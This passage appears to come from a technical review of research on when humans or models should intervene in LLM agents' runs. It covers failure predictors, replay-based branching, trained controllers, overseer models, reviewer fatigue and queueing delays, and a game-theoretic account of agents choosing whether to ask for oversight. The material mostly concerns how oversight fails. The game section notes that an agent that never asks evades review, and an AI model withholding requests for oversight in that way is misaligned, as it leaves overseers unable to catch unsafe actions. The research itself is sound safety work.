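| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.0–15.8% |

The predictor was very good at telling failing cases from succeeding ones. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen succeeding one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Yet undoing steps lowered success on HotPotQA by 0 to 26 points, depending on the agent. The tables include larger losses than the 26 points highlighted in the abstract. Warnings lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success by as much as 29 points on HotPotQA and by more than 34 on GAIA.

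AUROC measures how well a predictor ranks cases, not how an agent will react to an interruption. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the Qwen agent at once correctly answered "Gweilo". After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, and the benchmark marked it wrong. With MiniMax-M2.1, interventions tended to trigger more interventions until the agent ran out of steps. The share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

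In every case Vasudev and colleagues observed where an intervention disrupted a run that would have succeeded, the disruption came within the first two steps, so they advise against intervening that early. The evidence for waiting is mixed. When they blocked all interventions until after step 5, the Qwen agent still scored lower on HotPotQA with the rule (53%) than without it (57%). On ALFWorld, waiting eliminated the rule's gain.

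Even a real error may not need intervention. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used computers and websites, and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help. A rule that calls for intervention on every error will interrupt many agents that would have corrected themselves.

The only clear improvement came on ALFWorld, where warnings raised the Qwen agent's success by 2.8 points (*p* = 0.014, the probability of a gain at least this large if the warnings made no difference). This was the best result among at least four versions of the rule. If 0.014 has not already been adjusted for testing several versions, the researchers' correction would raise it to at least 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also report a 4.7-point gain from undoing steps in the pilot, but the gain over all 202 tasks was at most 2.1 points.

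The study's success rates are safer evidence than its pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions. For GLM-4.7, the study counts 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a large net gain, but the table above shows no gain on either benchmark. The counts and the table can't both be right if the counts refer to matched runs. The same recovery rates appear elsewhere in the paper as rates per intervention, which may explain the mismatch.

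### What a perfect predictor could add

Vasudev and colleagues also asked how much an oracle would help if it intervened only on runs that fail without intervention. That makes *d* zero, so the gain is *p·r*. On HotPotQA, the gain was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1.

These gains are small because the interventions seldom worked even when the agent needed them. The Qwen agent failed 43% of the time, so a gain of 7.7 points means the oracle recovered only about 18% of its failures. A better trigger cannot raise that share. A perfect judge that picked the better of two complete runs would have gained more, between 6.7 and 11.0 points, without interrupting either run.

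The oracle knew which runs to interrupt but could only undo a step or issue a generic warning, so the 4 to 8 points should not be read as a ceiling on oversight in general. The content of an intervention matters a great deal. In *RIPPLE* (2026), a study of coding agents, a specific critique raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points compared with no critique. A generic critique of similar length raised it by 2.2 points, and a critique that pointed the wrong way lowered it by 14.2.

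Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, built a critic on this principle. For each problem, the critic must cite evidence, propose a correction and specify how to verify it. A second check rejects any of the critic's notes that the evidence doesn't support. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the critic, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B improved on three coding benchmarks, from 65.9% to 73.8%, from 75.3% to 79.3% and from 32.4% to 41.3%. The largest gain for any agent was 15 points.

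The second of those results is the most informative, because the agent was already succeeding 75% of the time. At that rate, a rule helps only if *d* is less than a third of *r*. Vasudev and colleagues' interventions were far from meeting that condition, but Mei and colleagues' critic evidently met it. A low failure rate therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for an intervention to help.

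A high failure rate doesn't guarantee a gain either. Mei and colleagues found that a weaker agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, solved none of the tasks on their hardest benchmark with or without the critic, so its *p* was 100% and its *r* was zero. Longer explanations can also reduce success. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

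Recovery also depends on whether the failure produces an error signal. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested software that returns error messages to an agent and lets it retry. On one set of reading questions, this fixed 76.9% of the failures that had produced an error signal and 1.3% of those that hadn't. Most of the repairs were to the format of the answer. In another set of tasks, an agent made a payment although a required condition hadn't been met. This didn't raise an error, so the software had no message to return.

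### Can 50 tasks settle it?

Since *r* and *d* differ so much between agents, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them locally. A company would run 50 to 100 of its own tasks with and without the rule, estimate *p*, *r* and *d*, and switch the rule on only if *p* exceeds the break-even rate by a safe margin. Local testing is sensible because Jin and colleagues found that a set of instructions optimised for one model cut a stronger model's score on a question benchmark from 62.0% to 13.6%.

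*d* can only be estimated from runs that succeed without the rule, so the estimate is imprecise when the agent rarely succeeds. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time will have five or six successes in 50 tasks. If the rule disrupts three of five successful runs, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 23% to 88%.

The pilot probably did somewhat better than this by running each task three times. Its published figures are consistent with 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded and 134 failed without the rule. The rule would then have disrupted 9 of the successes and recovered 16 of the failures. If so, the interval for *d* is about 33% to 77%, though the true uncertainty is greater because three attempts at the same task are not independent.

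The same reconstruction gives a net gain of 7 runs in 150, or 4.7 points, which is the gain the pilot reported. The formula's "predicted" 4.5 points would then be the same result after rounding, so their agreement would be no evidence for the formula. The full set of 202 tasks is a better check. On it, the calibrated version of undoing steps, the one used for pilots, gained 1.1 points for the Qwen agent and 0.3 for GLM-4.7, so the pilot's estimate had the right direction but was far too large.

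A small pilot is much better at detecting large drops in performance. An agent that succeeds 64% of the time completes about 32 of 50 tasks, and a rule that lowered its success rate by 26 points would leave it with about 19, a drop few companies would miss. Vasudev and colleagues present detecting such drops as the pilot's main purpose, and 50 tasks may well be enough for that. They add that estimates from one kind of task, such as answering questions, probably won't carry over to another, such as coding.

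### Stronger agents and human reviewers

The agents in the study were weak by the standards of late 2026. On ALFWorld, the better of the two succeeded 14.7% of the time. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, report 91.8% on unseen games for a trained agent with only 7 billion parameters. Their script that searches each room in a fixed order solved all 134 of those games. On GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues' agents scored between 19% and 47%, while *Agent Behavior as Code* reports 76.4% for a conventional agent.

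On the one benchmark where the rule helped, current agents can therefore be far below the 82% break-even rate. The rule wouldn't necessarily do harm there now, since *r* and *d* would have changed as well, but the best evidence for a gain comes from a situation that a company with a good agent is unlikely to be in. There are still failures to repair in harder work. On *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, the best agent fully succeeded in 64.0% of its runs.

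The study also had no human reviewer. A clerk may know something that neither the agent nor a small predictor knows, such as that a supplier has just changed banks, and this should raise *r*. The clerk may also be slow or refuse good payments, which raises *d*. The formula applies to a clerk as well as to a model, but the rates have to come from tests with clerks.

### Weighting failures by harm

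A success rate counts every failure equally. If a disruption is instead *w* times as bad as a recovery is good, the value of the rule becomes *p·r* − *w*(1 − *p*)·*d*, and the break-even failure rate becomes *wd*/(*r* + *wd*).

In the ALFWorld pilot, a weight of 2 raises the break-even failure rate from 82% to 90%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the result changes from a gain of 4.5 points to a loss of 1.6 points.

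*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight of 2 for disruptions in a rule that decides when an agent should look at its surroundings again. In one test, the agent received out-of-date information in 106 ALFWorld tasks. Having it look again immediately every time produced 17 recoveries and 10 disruptions, which is a net gain of 7 if both count equally and a net loss of 3 if disruptions count double. The paper's selective rule produced 11 recoveries and 2 disruptions over 300 runs, and would remain worthwhile until a disruption counted 5.5 times as much as a recovery.

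A rule can also lower the success rate and still be worthwhile when failures are weighted by their cost. Suppose that, over 1,000 invoices, a clerk's review prevents five payments of $5,000 to fraudsters but delays 40 honest payments, at a cost of $50 each. If a late payment counts as a failure, the success rate falls by 3.5 points, but the company still saves $23,000, before paying for the clerk's time.

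Success rates especially undervalue a rule that can only stop a run. Stopping never completes a task, so *r* is zero and the break-even failure rate is 100%. Such a rule can never raise the success rate, however many frauds it prevents. A run that would have paid a fraudster and a run that the clerk halted in time both count as failures, so the two-by-two table puts them in the same cell.

Separate scores show how runs with and without the rule differ. *BizAgentBench* separately checks whether an agent reached its goal, followed the required process and met the protection requirements. A company could also assign a cost to each kind of outcome, then compare the average cost with and without the rule. It should choose those costs before it sees the results, since different costs can reverse the conclusion.

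## Replaying a run from the moment of decision

Suppose a clerk can freeze the agent's payments or let them through. The company's log records what happened after each decision, but not what would have happened if the clerk had made the opposite one.

Collecting more logs doesn't help much because clerks freeze payments that look suspicious, so the frozen payments were riskier from the start. Comparing them with the other payments would mix the effect of freezing with the effect of the risk that led clerks to freeze them.

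Running each task once with the rule and once without it gives both outcomes for the whole task, but not from the moment the rule fires, because the two runs may already have diverged by then. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed tasks with the same model at temperature 0, and the original failure recurred in only 68% of reruns. When they replayed the recorded outputs up to a chosen step and let the agents act freely after it, the failure recurred 81% of the time.

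### Going back to the same moment

Researchers can obtain the missing outcome by returning to the moment of decision and trying every option. With the payment agent, in a simulated company, they would:

1. Let the agent work, and record every action and every response from its tools.
2. Pick a moment, such as just before the agent pays an invoice with a new account number.
3. Restore the agent's history and the simulated bank, mailbox and records to that moment.
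4. Run one branch for each option. In one the agent pays and carries on, in another the clerk takes over, and in a third the run stops.
5. Score how each branch ends, subtract the cost of the clerk's time, and compare the scores.

The branches have the same past, so any difference between them comes from the option chosen or from chance afterwards. Restoring the state also preserves facts that aren't in the log. If the new account belongs to a fraudster, it belongs to one in every branch, even if nothing in the agent's transcript reveals it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that, for this reason, the average difference between branches estimates the effect of the choice across the situations the agent encounters.

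The third step, restoring the agent's workspace, is the hardest. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), the workspace's state consists of its files and the memory of its running programs, and restoring only the files leaves them inconsistent with the programs' memory. A safer method is to repeat the recorded actions from the start of the run and discard the replay if any response differs from the original.

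### Two runs with the same risk

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses branching to test a common trigger rule, which calls for help when an agent's predicted risk of failure passes a threshold. The paper argues that such a rule can go wrong even if the prediction is perfect.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure −1 and a stopped run 0, and handing the task over subtracts 0.05 from the score. Two runs each have an 82% risk of failure if the agent continues. The handover rates below are invented.

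| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure if the agent continues | 82% | 82% |
| Chance of success after a handover | 90% | 5% |
| Expected outcome of continuing | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Expected outcome of handing over | +0.75 | −0.95 |
| Outcome of stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Hand over | Stop |

Run B might be one in which the agent has already destroyed something that the task requires, so nobody can finish it. The two runs have the same risk but different intervention values. If the only choice is between intervening and continuing, the decision depends on the advantage

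Q(intervene) − Q(continue),

where Q is the expected outcome of an option, costs included. The advantage is +1.39 in run A and −0.31 in run B. A failure score carries information about Q(continue) but not about Q(intervene).

A rule that uses only the score must treat both runs alike. If the two kinds are equally common, handing both over earns −0.10 on average, stopping both earns 0, and a rule that could distinguish them would earn 0.375.

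Recalibrating the score with the usual methods does not make any new threshold rule possible. These methods apply a strictly increasing function, so the runs stay in the same order, and runs A and B, which had equal scores, still have equal scores. Suppose a company hands over every run that scores above 0.7, and recalibration turns 0.7 into 0.6. The runs that score above 0.6 on the new scale are the same runs that scored above 0.7 on the old one.

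The proof covers only thresholds the company is free to choose. Calibration still matters if the company calculates its threshold from costs, as in the formula *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*, because a badly calibrated score puts that threshold in the wrong place.

The argument also depends on interventions working in some cases and failing in others. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, if a handover always succeeded, the risk of failure would be all anyone needed to know. The formula with a reviewer who catches a share *r* of errors makes a similar assumption, since it uses the same *r* for every case. A clerk who can easily check a supplier's account number but knows nothing about customs duties would have a different catch rate for each.

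*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) provides independent support from research on coding agents. It describes a hypothetical agent that attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems, solving 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine in ten of its failures are on hard problems, where a retry works only 10% of the time. An alarm that detects hard problems would flag those failures and miss the ones on easy problems, which a retry would usually fix.

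Real alarms seem to behave similarly. Shi and Assunção scored each of 500 coding problems by how many other models failed it. This score uses no information from the run, yet it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors based on the first 20 steps of the run reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable beyond the problem's difficulty and the model's general ability. Such an alarm may justify stopping or calling a person, but it gives little reason to expect a retry to work.

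### Training on the value of stepping in

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on ALFWorld, the household text games, with agents built on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An intervention handed the game to the environment's expert planner, a program that tried to finish it within the 20-step limit. From each saved moment, they ran one branch in which the agent continued, one in which the planner took over and one in which the run ended. They then trained controllers to choose among the three from features of the run so far, such as the number of steps and the type of the latest action.

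They measured each controller's *regret*, which is the outcome of the best branch minus the outcome of the branch the controller chose, averaged over the test moments. In run A above, a controller that stops the run instead of handing it over has a regret of 0.75. A controller can't realistically reach zero regret, because which branch turns out best depends partly on luck. This luck doesn't bias a comparison between controllers tested on the same branches.

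In the central experiment, the training target changed while the features, the type of predictor and the method of setting thresholds stayed the same. The one exception was the last version below, which needed a different decision rule because it produced two numbers.

| What the predictor learned to estimate | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the run fails if the agent continues | 0.513 |
| The outcome of continuing | 0.451 |
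| Whether a handover succeeds | 0.124 |
| The outcome of a handover minus that of continuing | 0.152 |
| The outcome of a handover | 0.094 |
| The outcomes of both, separately | 0.069 |

Changing the prediction target from failure to the outcome of a handover cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Predicting the advantage itself did slightly worse than predicting the handover's outcome, probably because quitting is a third option. If continuing would earn −1 and a handover −0.8, the advantage favours a handover, but quitting is better than either. In these games, the expert's prospects also indicate the agent's, because a position the expert can't rescue is usually hopeless for the agent too.

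That shortcut requires a capable expert. When the researchers let the expert take only two or three steps and then ended the game, predicting the outcome of the handover gave higher average regret than predicting failure. Only the version that predicted both outcomes still did better than predicting failure. So a company with mediocre reviewers would be unwise to train its trigger on the reviewers' results alone.

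Recalibrating the agent's own confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged at 0.318. Among moments with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, the best choice was to intervene in 46% and to quit in 48%, and the two kinds of moment were mixed together along the risk scale.

Poor thresholds also explain some of the failure score's bad result. The standard risk-triggered rule had a regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for a controller that used all the features. When the researchers used the test results to choose the rule's thresholds and the order of its actions, its regret fell to 0.275. Better settings could have closed up to 0.231 of the 0.396 gap, although no company could choose them that way in practice.

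### Three hundred new games

In these offline tests, the expert was close to ideal and the controller chose only once. Zhang and colleagues then ran controllers live on 300 new games. After every step, the controller could quit, let the agent continue, or hand the rest of the game to GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

| Policy | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Handed over | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
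| Never intervene | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Hand over or quit on predicted failure | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 48.0% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on branches | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 35.0% | +0.020 |

The branch-trained controller handed games over less often than the failure-triggered rule and succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than a policy of always handing over, presumably because the small agent can finish some games that GPT-5.4 can't, so handing over every game disrupts some that were going well.

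The advantage over the failure-triggered rule appeared in all six groups of 50 games, but it was small in absolute terms. Quitting every game at the first decision would have earned −0.010, only 0.030 less than the best controller. The experiment also can't separate the effect of better handovers from that of better decisions to quit.

Gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention asked the same model to work out its answer again with a calculation or a search. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the 95% interval included zero.

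To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second attempt with the correct answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the original intervention was too weak for its timing to matter much. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, so the failure score may already have been nearly good enough there. The test isn't decisive, because when an intervention always works, the failure risk is enough to decide when to intervene. With the costs used here, the best rule would then be to intervene whenever the risk exceeds one in 15.

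Collecting branches roughly doubles the resources needed to gather training data. In a separate test, running only the quarter of additional branches where the predictor was least certain kept 92% of the gain. Once trained, the controller takes about 1.4 milliseconds per decision and runs no trial branches.

### One chance to step in

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to score the overseer as well as the timing. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer. In one kind of task, an agent must compensate a customer for late deliveries. It has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds, apply an annual cap and avoid confusing the customer with someone of the same name. Other tasks involve product recalls and damaged stock, and in the hardest versions some facts appear only in QR codes or handwriting. A program checks that the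 final state is exactly right, including refunds to the cent.

The overseer is a language model that follows a recorded run. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, it can let the action proceed or replace it with one other action. It may intervene only once per run and can't send the agent any advice. Canale and Soulis call this live oversight, though it is closer to approval than to on-the-loop supervision, because the action doesn't proceed until the overseer decides.

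After an intervention, the original agent continues alone five times from the restored state. It also continues five times from a placebo, which repeats its original action. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates. The placebo is needed because agents sometimes recover without help. When the researchers replayed an agent's own action at a random step of a failed run, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

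Each intervention also loses the overseer 5 points. An overseer that misses an error scores zero and forgoes any points it could have earned by repairing it. A needless intervention scores −5 if it does no damage and −65 if it cuts the agent's success rate from 100% to 40%.

Five models oversaw the same 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, without being told which were which. The last column shows how well the same models repaired the 62 failed runs afterwards.

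| Overseer | Failing runs with an intervention | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Net score | Effect when diagnosing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 | +47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 | +32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 | +37.1 |
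| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 | +45.2 |

Between them, the overseers saw 310 failing runs and intervened in all but 4. Yet success rose by only 31 to 46 points, so finding when and how to intervene to make a run succeed was much harder than recognising that it needed intervention.

The net scores depend heavily on the mix of runs, 71% of which were heading for failure. If the same rates held for an agent that fails 5% of the time, Gemini's net score would drop to about 2.4 points and GPT-6 Luna's to about 0.6, because most of Luna's interventions would then be false alarms. The researchers kept only runs with stable outcomes across restarts, which makes effects easier to measure but leaves out many failures caused by bad luck.

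In the diagnosis after the event, a model saw the complete run, knew that it had failed and could replace one action at any step. Small differences in this choice affected the outcome. In one compensation task, the agent had sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of 13 models replaced that email, and after each replacement the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of the five placebo runs from that step.

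Four models did both jobs. Three did about equally well at both, within the margin of error, but GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse live (*p* = 0.002). It tended to intervene early, and in 81% of failing runs it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the pending action, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. This result is enough to show that a company shouldn't choose an overseer only by how well it explains past failures, but one model out of four doesn't establish a general gap between explaining failures and preventing them.

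### What replay leaves out

Replay requires an environment that researchers can restore. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of an agent's local files and running programs. For a remote service, the system records a compensating action for each change, such as putting back an old database entry, and rejects requests that it can't undo. No compensating action can reliably reverse a transfer to a fraudster or undo the effect of an email that a customer has read. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) identifies hidden state and changing external services as further obstacles to replay.

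Companies most want human approval for irreversible actions, which researchers can usually replay only in a simulation. The results depend on how closely the simulated bank, suppliers and fraudsters resemble the real ones.

A single branch is also a noisy label, since the agent might act differently from the same starting point next time. Zhang and colleagues repeated some branches five times, and the best option changed at 4.2% of the ALFWorld moments and 8.3% of those in a second environment. Labels were much less stable in *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which also trains a controller on branches. Liu, Jiao and colleagues labelled 725 decision points three times, and the best action changed at 345 of them (48%). Their interventions last only one turn, so their options probably differ less from each other than continuing differs from handing over the whole game. Running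 more continuations per branch reduces the noise but takes proportionally more computation.

Each branch measures the value of one decision. An oversight rule that can trigger at every step changes which situations come up later, so it also needs to be tested in complete runs, as in the test with 300 games.

None of these experiments had a human reviewer. Zhang and colleagues used a planning program and then GPT-5.4, and Canale and Soulis used language models. These stand-ins don't get bored or take breaks, and they can't phone a supplier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models simulating an agent's user with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, and they objected less often when something went wrong. That study tested stand-ins for users rather than reviewers, but one that seldom objects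 would be a poor substitute for a reviewer too.

Replay is also harder with people because researchers can't reset a person's memory. A clerk who has seen how an invoice turned out can't judge it afresh in a second branch. Researchers would have to show the same restored moment to different clerks, chosen at random, and compare groups of people instead of two branches of the same run.

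## Simulations with modelled reviewers

Researchers can replace a clerk with a model, whose memory, unlike a person's, can be reset as often as they like. They must choose how often the simulated clerk errs, how fast it works and what goal it is given, and some results follow from those choices. For example, if the simulated clerk rejects every fraudulent invoice it sees, showing it more invoices can never let more fraud through. The simulation may still reveal something new, such as how much of the fraud a particular rule sends to the clerk.

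### A reviewer who is nearly always right

*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) simulates an oversight rule for e-discovery, in which lawyers search large collections of documents for material they must hand to the other side. Some documents, such as letters between a client and a lawyer, are privileged, and releasing one by mistake can forfeit its protection.

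An agent built on GPT-4o sorted documents from a synthetic collection of 5,000, which two attorneys had labelled. The system classified each document ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed. If the disagreement passed a threshold, the agent paused and sent the document to an attorney. The last column below gives the calculated results of escalating the same number of documents at random.

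| Rule | Documents escalated | Privileged documents wrongly released | Same number escalated at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Attorneys review everything | 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Escalation was bound to reduce wrongful releases, because the attorneys in this simulation hardly ever made one. The gap between the last two columns is more informative, because it suggests that the agent's errors were concentrated in the documents it was unsure about. If real attorneys caught only 60% of the errors escalated to them at the middle threshold, the wrongful release rate would be about 5.2% instead of 3.2%.

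Even the gap is hard to attribute to the threshold. The system had three other safeguards, including one that discarded unpromising reasoning steps and let the agent try again, and Sinha and colleagues didn't test each safeguard separately. They also don't explain how they produced the answers for escalated documents. The figures seem inconsistent too, because the agent's recall of 74% without escalation would normally mean that it missed 26% of privileged documents, not 8.3%.

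The agent stops and waits for the attorney, so this is selective approval rather than on-the-loop supervision, despite the paper's title. The main drawback is therefore the attorney time it requires, but the study did not time any working attorneys. The paper estimates that the middle threshold saves 76% of their hours because they see only 24% of the documents. If the documents that confuse the agent take an attorney twice as long as the rest, the saving falls to about 62%. The paper also calls the risk comparable to that of full manual review, although it is 3.2%, eight times the 0.4% for full manual review.

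### A reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose error rate rises with workload. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this reviewer to 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. A language model scored the risk of the less clear-cut actions, and the simulation varied the score at which an action went to the reviewer.

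| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to data from people. Without fatigue, the reviewer would be perfect, and escalating everything would let no dangerous actions through. The levels also wouldn't apply to ordinary work, since 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous.

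The study also gives reason to doubt that a simulation can score reviewers against a single correct label. Turan had a language model judge the same actions in three roles, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Some of this disagreement was built in, because the roles were designed to differ in their attitude to risk, so real reviewers may agree more or less than these did.

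### A reviewer with a queue

An accurate reviewer can still be too late. Engineers have studied this problem with operators who supervise several vehicles at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from an older formula for the number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

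Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person spends on it each time it does. If a payment agent runs for 40 minutes between alarms and each review takes 4 minutes, the fan-out, or the number of agents one clerk can oversee, is 11. But with eleven agents the clerk is busy every minute, and the arrangement works only if the agents need help one after another.

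Suppose instead that the clerk supervises eight such agents, which carry on working after an alarm. Together they raise 12 alarms an hour. The clerk can complete 15 reviews an hour, so there seems to be time to spare. If both the arrivals and the review times are random (Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed reviews), the average time from an alarm to the end of its review is

1 / (15 − 12) hours = 20 minutes.

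An alarm spends 16 of those 20 minutes waiting. The share of alarms that the clerk clears within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−(15 − 12)*t*), which is about 22% for five minutes, even though the clerk is idle for a fifth of the day.

With 14 alarms an hour, the average rises to 1 / (15 − 14) hours, or 60 minutes, and the clerk clears only 8% within five. A sixth more alarms has tripled the delay. At 15 an hour the queue grows without limit. (These are long-run averages. A queue this close to capacity takes days to reach them, so a clerk who starts each morning without a backlog would do better.)

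Under approval, this delay holds up payments to honest suppliers, while under supervision, the harm may be done before the clerk finishes the review. If the company has five minutes to recall a payment and the clerk gets 12 alarms an hour, the clerk finishes 78% of the reviews too late to recall it.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors of self-driving cars. A car can't wait in line, so if it needs supervision when all the supervisors are busy, it goes unsupervised. Under this model, with the payment figures, one clerk would miss 44% of the alarms and two clerks would miss 15%.

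*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies queueing theory to AI agents and compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the company has to add reviewers, change the rule or block the action. In one example, a purchase order of at least €50,000 waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody answers. Comparing averages is too lenient, because in the single-clerk queue, even when the average time to clear an alarm equals the time available, 37% of alarms take longer.

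The 20-minute figure is itself sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| What changes | Average time to clear an alarm | Cleared within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 min | 22% |
| 14 alarms an hour | 60 min | 8% |
| Reviews average 4.5 minutes | 45 min | 11% |
| Alarms arrive in groups of three | 40 min | 10% |
| Every review takes exactly 4 minutes | 12 min | 24% |
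| Each agent stops until the clerk answers | 8 min | 42% |
| Two clerks share the queue | 5 min | 64% |

In practice, alarms are likely to arrive in groups, since one change to a common invoice format could confuse all eight agents at once. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies this problem for remote operators of autonomous vehicles. The row in which agents stop and wait for the reviewer describes approval. A waiting agent raises no new alarms, which partly limits the queue, but the eight agents together do about 17% less work.

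The model also assumes that the clerk works equally fast and well at any load. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes an alternative by Savla and Frazzoli in which the time a task takes depends on how busy the operator has been. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The clerk in the example is busy 80% of the time at 12 alarms an hour and 93% at 14. At 70%, the clerk would supervise seven agents instead of eight, and the average delay would be 13 minutes.

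Queue models usually assume that the operator notices every alarm. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised they needed help.

Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to the interaction time in the fan-out formula, which lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator. The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The delays were measured in people and so count as findings, but the differences between versions are uncertain because only three people used each one.

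One person can nominally oversee many more machines than this. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 driverless vehicles, or 43 vehicles each. These people advise the driving software and don't control the vehicles directly (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The ratio is possible only if vehicles seldom need help and can wait safely when they do. A company can't adopt this ratio for payment agents without knowing how often those agents would need a person.

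### A reviewer who responds to the agent

In a game-theoretic simulation, the reviewer's behaviour can depend on the agent's. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent chooses at every step whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so the arrangement protects people only when the agent is willing to ask.

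In the main version, both players receive the same score, which falls by a large penalty for an unsafe action and by small costs for asking and overseeing. In one experiment the penalty was 50 and each cost was 0.1. With an invented 10% chance that an action is unsafe, the expected scores for a single step are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

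The agent and the human do best when the agent asks and the human oversees. But they can get stuck doing neither, because the agent only loses by asking a human who always trusts it, and the human only loses by overseeing an agent that never asks. Overman and Bayati prove that if a safe policy exists, there is one that uses the least possible oversight and from which neither player gains by switching to another safe choice. Two learners are not guaranteed to find that policy.

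In their experiments, the learners did find it. One agent had to cross a grid containing lava, which it had never encountered in training. The simulated human had no information about the goal and only picked a random move that avoided the lava, but violations fell from about 15% to zero.

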